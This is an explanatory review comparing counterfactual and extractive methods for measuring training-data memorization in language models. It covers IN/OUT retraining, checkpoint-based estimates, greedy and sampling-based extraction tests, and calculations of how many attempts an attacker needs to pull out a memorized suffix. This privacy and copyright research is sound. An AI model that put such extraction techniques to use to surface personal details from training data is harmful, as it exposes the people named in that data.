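# Counterfactual and extractive memorization in language models: which training examples each method finds

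## Background: memorized examples, rare text and template text

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large body of existing text, called its training data. Most of what it retains is general, such as spelling, grammar and widely stated facts. Sometimes it also retains a particular training text, which researchers call memorization. They use two main methods to find memorized texts. The counterfactual method compares models trained with and without a given text. The extractive method gives a model the opening of a text and checks whether the model produces the rest. The two methods tend to find different texts.

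Two articles from RealNews, a collection of pages from news sites, show how this can happen. One reports that a Texas honors student's suspension for saying that homosexuality was wrong has been rescinded. It names the school, Western Hills High, and quotes a spokesman for the group that supported the student. The other tells investors in Digital Realty Trust that new stock options have begun trading for the February 2014 expiration, and that a formula has identified one put and one call contract "of particular interest". RealNews also contains a nearly identical notice to investors in Abercrombie & Fitch, with a different expiration date, a strike price of $34.00 instead of $45.00, and a bid of $1.97 instead of $1.00.

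Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million RealNews articles. Models trained on the school story correctly predicted about 28 percentage points more of its words and word-pieces than models not trained on it. For the Digital Realty notice, the gain was under four points.

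In what sense has a model memorized each? The school story is the easier case, since a model predicts it much better for having trained on it. A model does almost as well on the options notice without it, because the sister notices teach the same wording. Yet a model given the first line of the notice could probably write out a good stretch of the frame exactly, and that is what an extractive test looks for. (The prices are another matter. Zhang and colleagues did not run an extractive test on these articles, so how much of the notice would come out is a guess.)

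### Training, generation and copies

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The probability the model assigns to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn.

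*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would best meet this objective by memorizing what follows every opening in the training set. Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 passages generated by OpenAI's GPT-2, chosen because they looked memorized, and found that over 600 were verbatim training text. Many people had concluded that such models memorize almost nothing, because GPT-2's prediction error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on unseen text, even after about twelve passes over 40 gigabytes of web text. That small average difference hid a minority of texts that the model predicted extremely well.

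To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the input and repeats. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. In an extractive test, the tester gives the model the opening part of a training text (the prefix) and compares the model's output with the part that follows (the suffix).

Counterfactual memorization is how much better models predict an example when it was in their training data than when it was not. The example's IN models are those trained on it, and its OUT models are those trained without it.

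Extractive memorization means that a model reproduces a training text word for word when given too little input to determine it. Papers call such a text extractable.

Reproducing a text is evidence of memorization only when the prompt gives the model too little input to determine it. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the less obvious example of a model asked to count from 1 to 1,000, which will probably get it right and needs no stored copy of the list to do so. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore require a matched comparison, in which the same extraction test is run on comparable text that the model never trained on. A failed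 extraction test proves little about whether the model memorized the text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs, and a model can hold a text that no prompt brings out.

Copies complicate both procedures, and web text contains many of them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found 61,036 exact copies of a 61-word passage of wedding-design advice in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. A near-duplicate is a training example almost identical to another by a stated similarity measure. Lee and colleagues show two sentences that differ mainly by a comma, and two flight advertisements, one for Halifax to Basel and one for Maui to Dubrovnik, that are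 identical except for the places, months and number of flights.

Researchers must choose how similar two texts have to be to count as near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues used a faster method to find candidate pairs, then kept those with an edit similarity above 0.8. To calculate edit similarity, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from one. Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7. By the stricter rule, near-duplicates made up about 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in RealNews. One cluster in C4 contained 250,933 documents.

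### Why rare and template are not opposites

A rare example is a training example whose content few or no other training examples share. Template text, often described as "templatic" in the literature, comes from a fixed frame with a few changing slots, so many training examples nearly match. The school story is a rare example and the options notice is template text. Rarity depends on what else is in the collection, while a template is a way of producing text, so the two terms are not opposite ends of a single scale.

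Distinctive text can be common without being template text. News sites reprint each other's articles, and Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in their news collections arose this way. If a hundred sites had carried the school story, it would no longer have been rare, but it still would not have been a template. Popular books are a larger example because people quote the same passages across the web. The experiments in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered a near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The novel is distinctive, but its passages are repeated too widely to count as rare here.

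Templates can also contain rare content. Zhang and colleagues show four pages from a version of C4 from which near-duplicates had already been removed. Each page is an automatic placeholder on an alumni site that gives one person's name and high school, and the template text is identical on all four. Their counterfactual scores range from 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as for the options notices, although each person's name may appear on no other page in the collection.

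This is partly because the score averages over all the tokens in a page, and these pages run to about ninety words. The name appears six times, but after the first time a model can copy it from a few lines up. Only the first appearance and the name of the school require information specific to that page. A model could learn both perfectly and the average would barely change. A low score on template text therefore shows that the page as a whole was predictable from other pages, but the model may still have retained the one private detail in it.

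The same overlap appears when researchers sort extractable texts. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the texts that a family of open models could complete verbatim into three groups. Recitation covers texts with more than five copies in the training data. Reconstruction covers only sequences that repeat or count upward, a much narrower definition of a template than one that would include the options notice. Recollection covers the rest. This last group should have been the rare texts, but much of it was legal and liturgical prose. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the models had memorized small differences in translation or numbering between versions of a familiar text. If so, these texts are rare variants of common material, and neither label alone describes them well.

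An example can be memorized under both the counterfactual and the extractive definition. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that counterfactual memorization is not the opposite of the kind that shows up in generated text. With the right prompt, a model may well reproduce an example that has a high counterfactual score.

### The question for constrained generation

In all these cases the model continues a text, and many continuations would be acceptable. A translation, by contrast, has to be faithful to its source sentence, as a summary has to be faithful to its document. Researchers call such tasks constrained generation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) makes the same distinction but uses the term "directed" generation for tasks in which the output is a transformation of the input.

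Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, describe the constraint as a matter of degree: the number of different correct answers that an input allows. Correcting grammar allows few, translation more, and telling a story a great many. To vary the constraint directly, they cut every source sentence in a translation dataset to a chosen percentage of its length, left the target sentences whole, and trained separate models for each percentage. The task ranged from ordinary translation, with the full source, to inventing a sentence with no source at all. As the source got shorter, the models' probabilities spread over more possible outputs.

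An extractive test for translation has to withhold some of the source sentence. A model that is given the whole source and outputs exactly the training target (called replication) may simply have translated well, particularly if the sentence is short and has one obvious translation. *Finding Memo* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) therefore checks whether the model still produces the full training target from at most three quarters of the source sentence. Earlier work on memorization in constrained generation had used only the counterfactual definition.

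The counterfactual and extractive procedures had both been applied to translation, but no one had explained how their results relate. Raunak and Menezes listed this among their open questions. They cited Zhang and colleagues as having shown that, in language models, the two procedures elicit samples with different characteristics, "with rarity vs templaticity being a prominent difference mode". They wrote that the differences and similarities still needed quantitative analysis for constrained generation tasks such as translation.

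The language-model half of that statement is a little stronger than the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues computed counterfactual scores and found that examples with many near-duplicates scored low. They contrasted this with earlier papers, which had found that models reproduced repeated text more often, but they did not run both procedures on the same examples and compare the results. The contrast is plausible, and there is a clear reason to expect it, but in 2022 the evidence for it came from separate studies.

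### Privacy, copyright and reliability

Privacy concerns are usually about rare text. One passage that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 contained a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address. It came from a single training document. The person had posted these details as the contact for a software project, but the model could produce them in any setting. Prashanth and colleagues likewise suggest that privacy research concentrate on recollection.

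A privacy audit needs more than counterfactual scores. Computing them requires the training data and the means to train many models, which an outside attacker rarely has. A high score shows that a document affected the models, but not that anyone can extract it. An auditor who looked only at high-scoring documents would also miss the alumni pages.

Copyright law gives a reason to focus on repeated texts. Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringement in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only where extracting the work is straightforward. If they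 are right, a low counterfactual score is no defence. Popular lyrics can have a low score even if the model can recite them, because they appear on so many pages that removing one page would change little.

But extraction also finds a lot of text that is unlikely to prompt a copyright lawsuit. Carlini (2025) recalls in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that almost all the training text his team extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate found in many places on the internet. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that between 55% and 90% of the sequences classified as memorized under earlier metrics were statistically likely anyway, so a model could have produced them without training on those particular sequences. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026)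 argues that memorization as computer scientists measure it should not be used as a proxy for infringement at all. A count of extracted passages is therefore of little use to a court unless text such as song lyrics is counted separately from boilerplate such as cookie notices.

In translation, the main problem with memorization is wrong output. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a Polish source that begins with the words for the Trinidad and Tobago team and then names the sport. When the source is cut off before the sport, the model still outputs "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Football is correct in this case, but the model would presumably have supplied it for some other sports too, and a reader who doesn't know Polish could not spot the error.

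Dankers and Raunak acknowledge that users rarely encounter such failures, but argue that they are worth studying because they go far beyond ordinary mistranslation. The remedy depends on which training pairs cause them. If most of those pairs are odd, noisy one-offs, the developer should filter the data for quality. If most are template text, filtering pair by pair may miss them because each pair can look harmless alone, so the developer has to target near-duplicates.

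## Scoring an example by training with and without it

The counterfactual definition began with classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" to images. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) scores a training example by taking the probability that a trained classifier gives the example its training label, and subtracting the same probability for a classifier trained without that example. If the difference is large (Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold), the classifier has memorized the label, because the other examples were not enough to predict it.

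Feldman wanted to explain why accurate classifiers fit even their odd and mislabelled examples. Suppose a training set contains one photograph of an unusual kind of bird. The training algorithm cannot determine whether more such birds will appear in new images or whether this one is an outlier. If the data contain many one-off examples, an algorithm that skips them all will lose accuracy on new images, so it has to memorize the outliers along with the useful examples. Since the theory is about rare examples, it is not surprising that the measure also picks out rare text.

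Leaving out one example at a time takes a lot of compute, because training is partly random and each example therefore needs several retrained models of its own. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that a dataset of 50,000 images would require millions of training runs. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, which made it an IN model for those images and an OUT model for the rest. This let them score every image in a dataset with 2,000 to 4,000 runs.

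One shortcut was to train a network once on all the data and then retrain only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorized examples, because the earlier layers had already been trained on every image, including the ones the OUT models were supposed to exclude.

### The procedure, with a worked example

Zhang and colleagues adapted the subset method to language models. The steps are:

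1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training data, each holding the same fraction $r$ of it.
2. Train a new model from scratch on each subset, with the same settings every time.
3. Measure how well each model predicts the example of interest.
4. Put the models whose subset contained the example in the IN group and the rest in the OUT group.
5. Subtract the OUT group's mean performance from the IN group's.

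To score another example, a researcher repeats only the last three steps, which involve no training. In symbols, the counterfactual memorization of an example $x$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset, $A(S)$ is the model that the training algorithm $A$ produces from it, and $M$ is the measure of performance. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all possible subsets and the randomness of training. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so step 5 estimates it from the trained models.

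Suppose a researcher trains six models, each on half of a collection, and wants to score a local news story and an options notice. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Trained on the story? | Accuracy on the story | Trained on the notice? | Accuracy on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.62 | yes | 0.81 |
| 2 | no | 0.31 | yes | 0.79 |
| 3 | yes | 0.58 | no | 0.76 |
| 4 | no | 0.35 | yes | 0.83 |
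| 5 | yes | 0.66 | no | 0.80 |
| 6 | no | 0.30 | no | 0.75 |

For the story, the IN models are 1, 3 and 5, with a mean of 0.62. The OUT models are 2, 4 and 6, with a mean of 0.32, so the story scores 0.30. For the notice, the IN models are 1, 2 and 4, with a mean of 0.81, and the other three average 0.77, so it scores 0.04. All six models predict the notice better than any of them predicts the story, but training on the notice makes little difference to how well they predict it.

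### Why one pair of models is too noisy

The more obvious experiment, comparing two models whose training data differ by a single example, is unreliable because even models trained on the same data differ. They start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. In the table, comparing only models 2 and 5 would give the notice a score of −0.01, while comparing only models 4 and 6 would give it 0.08.

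Averaging over more models reduces this noise. If a model's accuracy on a document typically varies by $s$ from one run to the next, the typical error in the score is $s\sqrt{1/n_{\text{in}} + 1/n_{\text{out}}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of IN and OUT models. If $s$ is five percentage points, a single pair gives an error of about seven points, which would obscure the notice's score. With 100 IN models and 300 OUT models, the error is about 0.6 of a point. *TRAP* (2026) makes the same point about two models trained on opposite halves of a dataset. The difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual score, so it would be right on average over many repetitions, but any one pair is noisy.

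Researchers can remove randomness from a comparison between training runs by replaying the same random choices in each. Speck and Shepard (2026) did this in *Learned, Then Lost* to measure the effect of single passages directly. They trained 32 copies of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, or weights, and each copy took 9.8 hours. Runs with the same random seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one row of text in some of the runs with a row containing a 194-token passage.

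Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it slightly better than models that had seen a different one, by about 0.04 nats per token, or roughly a 4% higher probability for each token. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. Their test would probably have detected an effect of the original size for one passage, but could easily have missed it for the other.

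Changing one row slightly altered all the training that followed. At the final step, an altered run differed most from the matching unaltered run on a passage that the altered run had never seen. Speck and Shepard therefore had to compare altered runs with each other and average over eight seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) proposes an efficient way to trace predictions to training data, and checking it against real retraining took even more runs. Removing 50 sequences one at a time and averaging over 50 seeds required 2,550 runs, on a training set of only 1,024 sequences.

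### Accuracy, probability or loss

In step 3, researchers can measure performance in several ways. Per-token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model gives the correct token its highest probability, given the true text before it. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. Since lower loss is better, a loss-based score subtracts the IN mean from the OUT mean. The geometric-mean probability is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, which converts the loss back into a typical probability per token.

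Accuracy and probability-based measures can disagree sharply about the same text. Suppose a text has four tokens, and every model predicts the first three with probability 0.9. The last is a surname, to which an OUT model gives probability 0.001 and an IN model 0.3. If the IN model gives another surname a higher probability, both models have 75% accuracy and the accuracy-based score is zero. But the geometric-mean probability rises from 0.16 to 0.68, and the loss falls by 1.4 nats per token. Accuracy misses much of what the IN model has learned, but it is closer to what an extractive test would find, because greedy decoding would also get the surname wrong.

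Loss has the opposite weakness because it weights a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand the same as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty. A document can therefore have a high loss-based score even if nobody could get a model to write it out.

Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy because it is easy to interpret. A score of 0.28 means a difference of 28 percentage points in accuracy. They also tried a version that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where raw accuracy can change only slightly. The two versions ranked documents similarly, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 (1 would mean the same order). Both versions start from accuracy, though, so this does not show that a loss-based score would produce the same ranking.

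### The design of the 400-model study

Besides the 400 RealNews models, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 on C4 and 400 on English Wikipedia articles. They used the first 2,097,152 (2^21) documents of each collection. Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 epochs, or passes, over a random quarter of its collection's documents, so each document had on average 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. In total, the training was equivalent to 6,000 full passes over each collection.

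A larger fraction $r$ makes each model closer to one trained on all the data, which is the model people usually care about, but it leaves fewer OUT models for each example. Feldman and Zhang chose 70%. Training on a quarter of the data takes much less compute per model, but the scores then describe models that had only that quarter to learn from. It also removes many of the near-duplicates that would otherwise lower a document's score, an effect that *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines.

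To test whether 400 models were enough, Zhang and colleagues divided them into separate groups, scored every document with each group, and compared the rankings. Rankings from small groups differed a good deal, but by 96 models per group the rank correlation was levelling off near 1. They also report a correlation of at least 0.992 between a group of 192 and the full 400, but this is weaker evidence because the 192 models are among the 400. The comparison of separate groups suggests that about a hundred models are enough to rank the whole collection. A researcher who needs an accurate score for one particular document may want more.

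Longer training raised the scores. The scores of about 59% of RealNews documents rose steadily throughout, and no document's score fell by more than noise or early instability could explain. The models were trained for 60 epochs, far more than developers normally use on large collections, and began to overfit (to get worse on new text while still improving on their training text) around the fifth epoch.

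Feldman notes that the average memorization score should equal the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. On RealNews, the models averaged 47.6% on their training text and 31.1% on unseen text, so the average article should have scored about 0.165. The reported distribution fits this average, since only 0.5% of articles never rose above 0.1 and 85% never rose above 0.2. The school story, at 0.28, is therefore well above average but not extreme, while the options notices are near the bottom. In a model trained for a single pass, the gap would be much narrower and most scores much closer to zero, so a threshold from this study should not be applied to such a model. The ranking of examples may hold up better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that, and they acknowledge that their models and datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones.

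### A score for a recipe

Because of this averaging, the score describes a training recipe, meaning a type of model, a set of training settings and a collection of data, rather than any one released model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) calls it "architectural" memorization for this reason. If someone complains that a particular chatbot has memorized their home address, a high score for the page containing the address shows that models trained this way tend to retain it, but not whether that chatbot did.

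The mean can also hide differences among the IN models. If half of them learned a page perfectly and the other half learned nothing from it, the page would get the same score as one that every IN model had half learned. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that researchers should study how an example changes the whole spread of possible models. They found examples that drastically changed this spread without necessarily changing the mean.

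*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) offers a different calculation for questions about one specific model. The method fixes every random choice in training, then works backwards through the entire run to calculate how the finished model's prediction would change if each training example had counted for slightly more or less. The paper tests this on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) of Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. The method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of removing a random 1% of the data and retraining, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

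This method takes three to five times as much compute to explain the prediction of a single text as it does to train the model. A counterfactual score measures a document's effect on the prediction of that same document, so every document needs its own calculation. That much compute might be justified for a handful of disputed pages, but not for ranking two million.

### Using checkpoints from a single training run

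Lesci and colleagues found a way to avoid retraining altogether, at the price of giving up scores for individual documents. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. With these, a researcher can see how well the model predicted a batch of text just before training on it and at any later time. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the model was getting better at text in general. To remove that part, the researcher subtracts the improvement over the same period on held-out text, which the model never trained on. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

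$$\text{effect} = (\text{batch later} - \text{batch before}) - (\text{held-out later} - \text{held-out before})$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −2.90 to −2.70 on the batch and from −2.92 to −2.80 on the held-out text. The estimated memorization is the first increase minus the second, 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 nats per token.

The subtraction gives the right answer under two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the model would have improved as much on the batch as on the held-out text, on average, if it had not trained on the batch. This allows the held-out text to be harder than the batch. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

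Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They evaluated about 16,300 sequences at 96 checkpoints, which took a lot of computation but no training. Larger models memorized more and forgot less, and the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass over the data, many batches no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effect. This agrees with what Speck and Shepard measured for their two passages.

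The method yields only averages, because held-out text shows how much the model would have improved on a group of documents without training on them, but not on a single document. Batches are random mixtures, so a batch average cannot show whether the school story or the options notice was responsible for it. A researcher could, in principle, sort the sampled documents into rare and template groups and estimate each group's effect separately. Each group would need held-out documents of the same kind, because a model may well improve on template text at a different rate from other text.

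### The prior-aware metric

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, from February 2026, gives a result for each individual text and needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. The metric divides the probability of a suffix after its true prefix by the average probability of the same suffix after thousands of other prefixes drawn at random from the training data (5,000 in the large experiments). "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by", but also fairly likely after many other openings, so the ratio is low. The metric counts a text as memorized if the ratio is above a threshold and the suffix is likely enough after its own prefix for someone to extract it.

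The researchers checked the ratio against real counterfactual scores in two small experiments. In one, they chose 50 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each passage ended in a name, and the names appeared in the collection anywhere from once to hundreds of times. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on everything, then retrained it without each passage in turn. The correlation between the ratio and the counterfactual score was 0.71, and the rank correlation was 0.65. Part of this agreement arises because both scores are calculated from the log-probability of the suffix in the full model. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and recommend the ratio for ranking texts, not as a substitute for the counterfactual score.

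In the other experiment, they planted exact copies and loose near-duplicates of 25 target sequences in sets of 1,000 training sequences, and varied the ratio of exact copies to near-duplicates. Both measures rose with the share of exact copies. The experiment took more than 350 models.

I would expect the metric to go wrong on template text, however.

 

A stock phrase from the options notices is very unlikely after a random prefix and nearly certain after the right one. The ratio should therefore be high, and the metric would probably count the notice as memorized even though its counterfactual score is tiny. The planted near-duplicates would not have exposed this problem because they made up as much as 18% of the training sequences, so a random prefix would often have come from one of them. In a real collection, even a large template is a tiny fraction of the whole. If this is right, much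 of the template text is missing from the researchers' estimate of how many supposedly memorized sequences are merely common. The metric also needs a new threshold for each model, and the researchers have tested it only on base models, before the further training that turns them into chatbots.

### Other estimates for large models

Ghosh and colleagues suggest replacing the OUT models with unseen strings that are about as frequent as the string being scored, and using the model's loss on those strings as the baseline. This works well in their experiments because they generate the strings themselves and therefore know their frequencies. It is much harder to tell which unseen news stories are as frequent as a given one.

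Influence functions, an older alternative, estimate from the finished model how its predictions would shift if training had given one example slightly less weight. The standard formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which language models rarely do. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on models trained with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. The examples these versions ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The test concerned the effect of training examples on other texts, so it is only indirect evidence about how well influence functions would estimate a counterfactual score.

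Researchers who stay with retraining have to economize. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* 

A 2026 paper applies the subset method to reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Each run required fine-tuning a large model, so the researchers could leave each pair of answers out only five times, and they warn that this may make their scores vary a lot.

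With the largest models, the most dependable approach so far is to plan the comparison before training. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen Wikipedia documents extra weight in training a seven-billion-parameter model. The extra weight made a relatively small difference to memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of models for this kind of comparison, with one or eight billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. Each model has a standard version and a version trained with added book passages, biographies and test questions.

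Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing any matching documents already in the collection. The texts assigned zero copies serve as the OUT comparison for the rest, so one training run is enough to estimate the average effect of a given number of copies. They found that the same number of copies led to less memorization in the larger collection. The design cannot score a document that was already in the collection, such as the school story. But some of the added biographies are templates filled in with details such as a name, a birthday and an identification number, so researchers can test how well a model retains each detail.

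## Testing whether a model completes an example from its opening

An extractive test needs only one trained model, so researchers can run it on models that are far too expensive to retrain hundreds of times. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, chose it over the counterfactual method for this reason. The basic test has five steps:

1. Choose a text from the training data.
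2. Split it into a prefix and a suffix, for example the first 50 tokens and the next 50.
3. Give the model the prefix and nothing else.
4. Generate as many tokens as the suffix contains, usually by greedy decoding.
5. Count the text as extractable if the output matches the suffix exactly.

Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model's most probable continuation of "My phone number is" is "555-6789", the number is extractable.

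A single test takes about a second, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that fully testing a six-billion-parameter model on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code, would take more than 30 years on one graphics processor. They tested samples of about 50,000 sequences instead, which took a few hours.

Step 5 compares the output with only one suffix. A model that continues the Digital Realty notice with the strike price from the Abercrombie & Fitch notice therefore fails the test, even if everything it wrote came from training text. Carlini and colleagues found considerably more memorized text when they searched the entire training collection for the model's output, but this search was too slow for their main experiments. The standard test probably misses some memorized template text, particularly when the suffix includes a slot whose contents vary.

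### How the definition developed

In their earlier study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues allowed any prompt. A string $s$ was extractable if there was some prompt $c$ after which $s$ was the model's most probable continuation of that length:

$$s = \underset{s' :\, |s'| = |s|}{\arg\max}\; P(s' \mid c)$$

Nobody can check every possible continuation of a prompt, so in practice greedy decoding or another generation method replaces the maximum.

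This definition also covers harmless knowledge, such as the spelling of common words. The GPT-2 study therefore called a string $k$-eidetic memorized only if it was extractable and appeared in at most $k$ training examples. Each web page was one example, so a phone number printed ten times on one page and nowhere else satisfied the limit for $k = 1$. With a small $k$, the definition covers only text found in few training examples, so the extractive method has no built-in preference for repeated text, even if it mostly finds repeated text.

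The 2022 paper dropped this limit and restricted the prompt instead. A string is "extractable with $k$ tokens of context" if the model produces it by greedy decoding from the $k$ tokens that precede it in the training data. Here $k$ is the length of the prefix, not a number of documents. This definition rules out prompts such as "Repeat the following sentence", which the GPT-2 study had avoided only by keeping its prompts short.

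Unless the test limits how many times a text may appear in the training data, it counts a completed software licence the same as a completed private address. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25. The model completed many of them, especially licences and other boilerplate.

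The lengths of the prefix and suffix strongly affect the results. Carlini and colleagues always used a 50-token suffix but varied the prefix. The six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of their sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. Both figures come from a sample that deliberately included many repeated texts, so neither is a rate for the whole Pile. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses 32 tokens for both parts and tests only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. It also records the share of the 32 suffix tokens that the model gets right, and calls a sequence "extractable" only if all 32 are correct. Two papers can therefore report quite different extraction rates for the same model without contradicting each other.

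### Measuring the probability of extraction

Greedy decoding can miss a memorized text because it makes only one attempt, which fails if a single token is wrong. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Given the first 50 tokens of a training text, Pythia 12B produced the next 36 correctly under greedy decoding. The model ranked the correct token after that second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged. If it had chosen the correct token, it would have completed the suffix.

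Many deployed systems choose each token at random, favoring more probable tokens, instead of using greedy decoding. One common version, top-$k$ sampling, chooses only among the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 40$, Pythia 12B had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix on any one attempt.

For a suffix $s$ of $L$ tokens, this chance is the product of the token probabilities:

$$p_s = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

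A tester can calculate the probability of the true suffix without generating any text. The model processes the prefix and the true suffix together in one pass, and the tester reads off the probability of each correct token. For top-$k$ sampling, the tester first sets the probability of every token outside the top $k$ to zero and rescales the others.

The chance of failing on every one of $n$ independent attempts is $(1 - p_s)^n$. To succeed at least once with probability $p$, an attacker therefore needs

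$$n \ge \frac{\log(1 - p)}{\log(1 - p_s)}$$

Hayes and colleagues call a text $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if the model has a probability of at least $p$ of producing it at least once in $n$ attempts. In the Pythia example, the probability of success on each attempt, $p_s$, is 0.162. A 50% chance of at least one success takes $\log 0.5 / \log 0.838 \approx 3.9$, or four attempts. A 95% chance takes $\log 0.05 / \log 0.838 \approx 17$ attempts.

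The number of samples rises steeply as the suffix gets longer, because each token adds another factor to the product. The table assumes all the correct tokens in a suffix have the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of a 10-token suffix | Samples for 95% | Chance of a 50-token suffix | Samples for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.005 | 580 |
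| 0.5 | 0.001 | 3,067 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Greedy decoding would complete every suffix in the top two rows, although one of them takes 580 samples to extract reliably. Greedy decoding can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it. On 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, Hayes and colleagues measured a greedy extraction rate of 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B. With unlimited sampling, the rate rose to 9.04%. But an attacker who wants to be 99.9% sure of extracting each text needs about 170 samples per text to match the greedy rate.

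The greedy test can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile, but a lower sampling rate for every number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values for $n$ and $p$ because the right choice depends on what the attacker wants. For example, an attacker who can check a credit card number against an outside source can still succeed after several wrong guesses.

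### Predictable text and matched comparisons

The main weakness of an extractive test is that a model can complete predictable text it never saw. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the sequences GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. GPT-2 was a rough equivalent of the counterfactual method's OUT model, though both collections came from the web and probably shared some popular passages.

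Hayes and colleagues also ran their test on the same Pythia model with 10,000 spam emails it had not trained on. Given 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90% chance of completing 0.3% of the spam emails correctly, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails, which were in its training data. The difference suggests that the test detects memorization, but spam and office correspondence may not be equally predictable.

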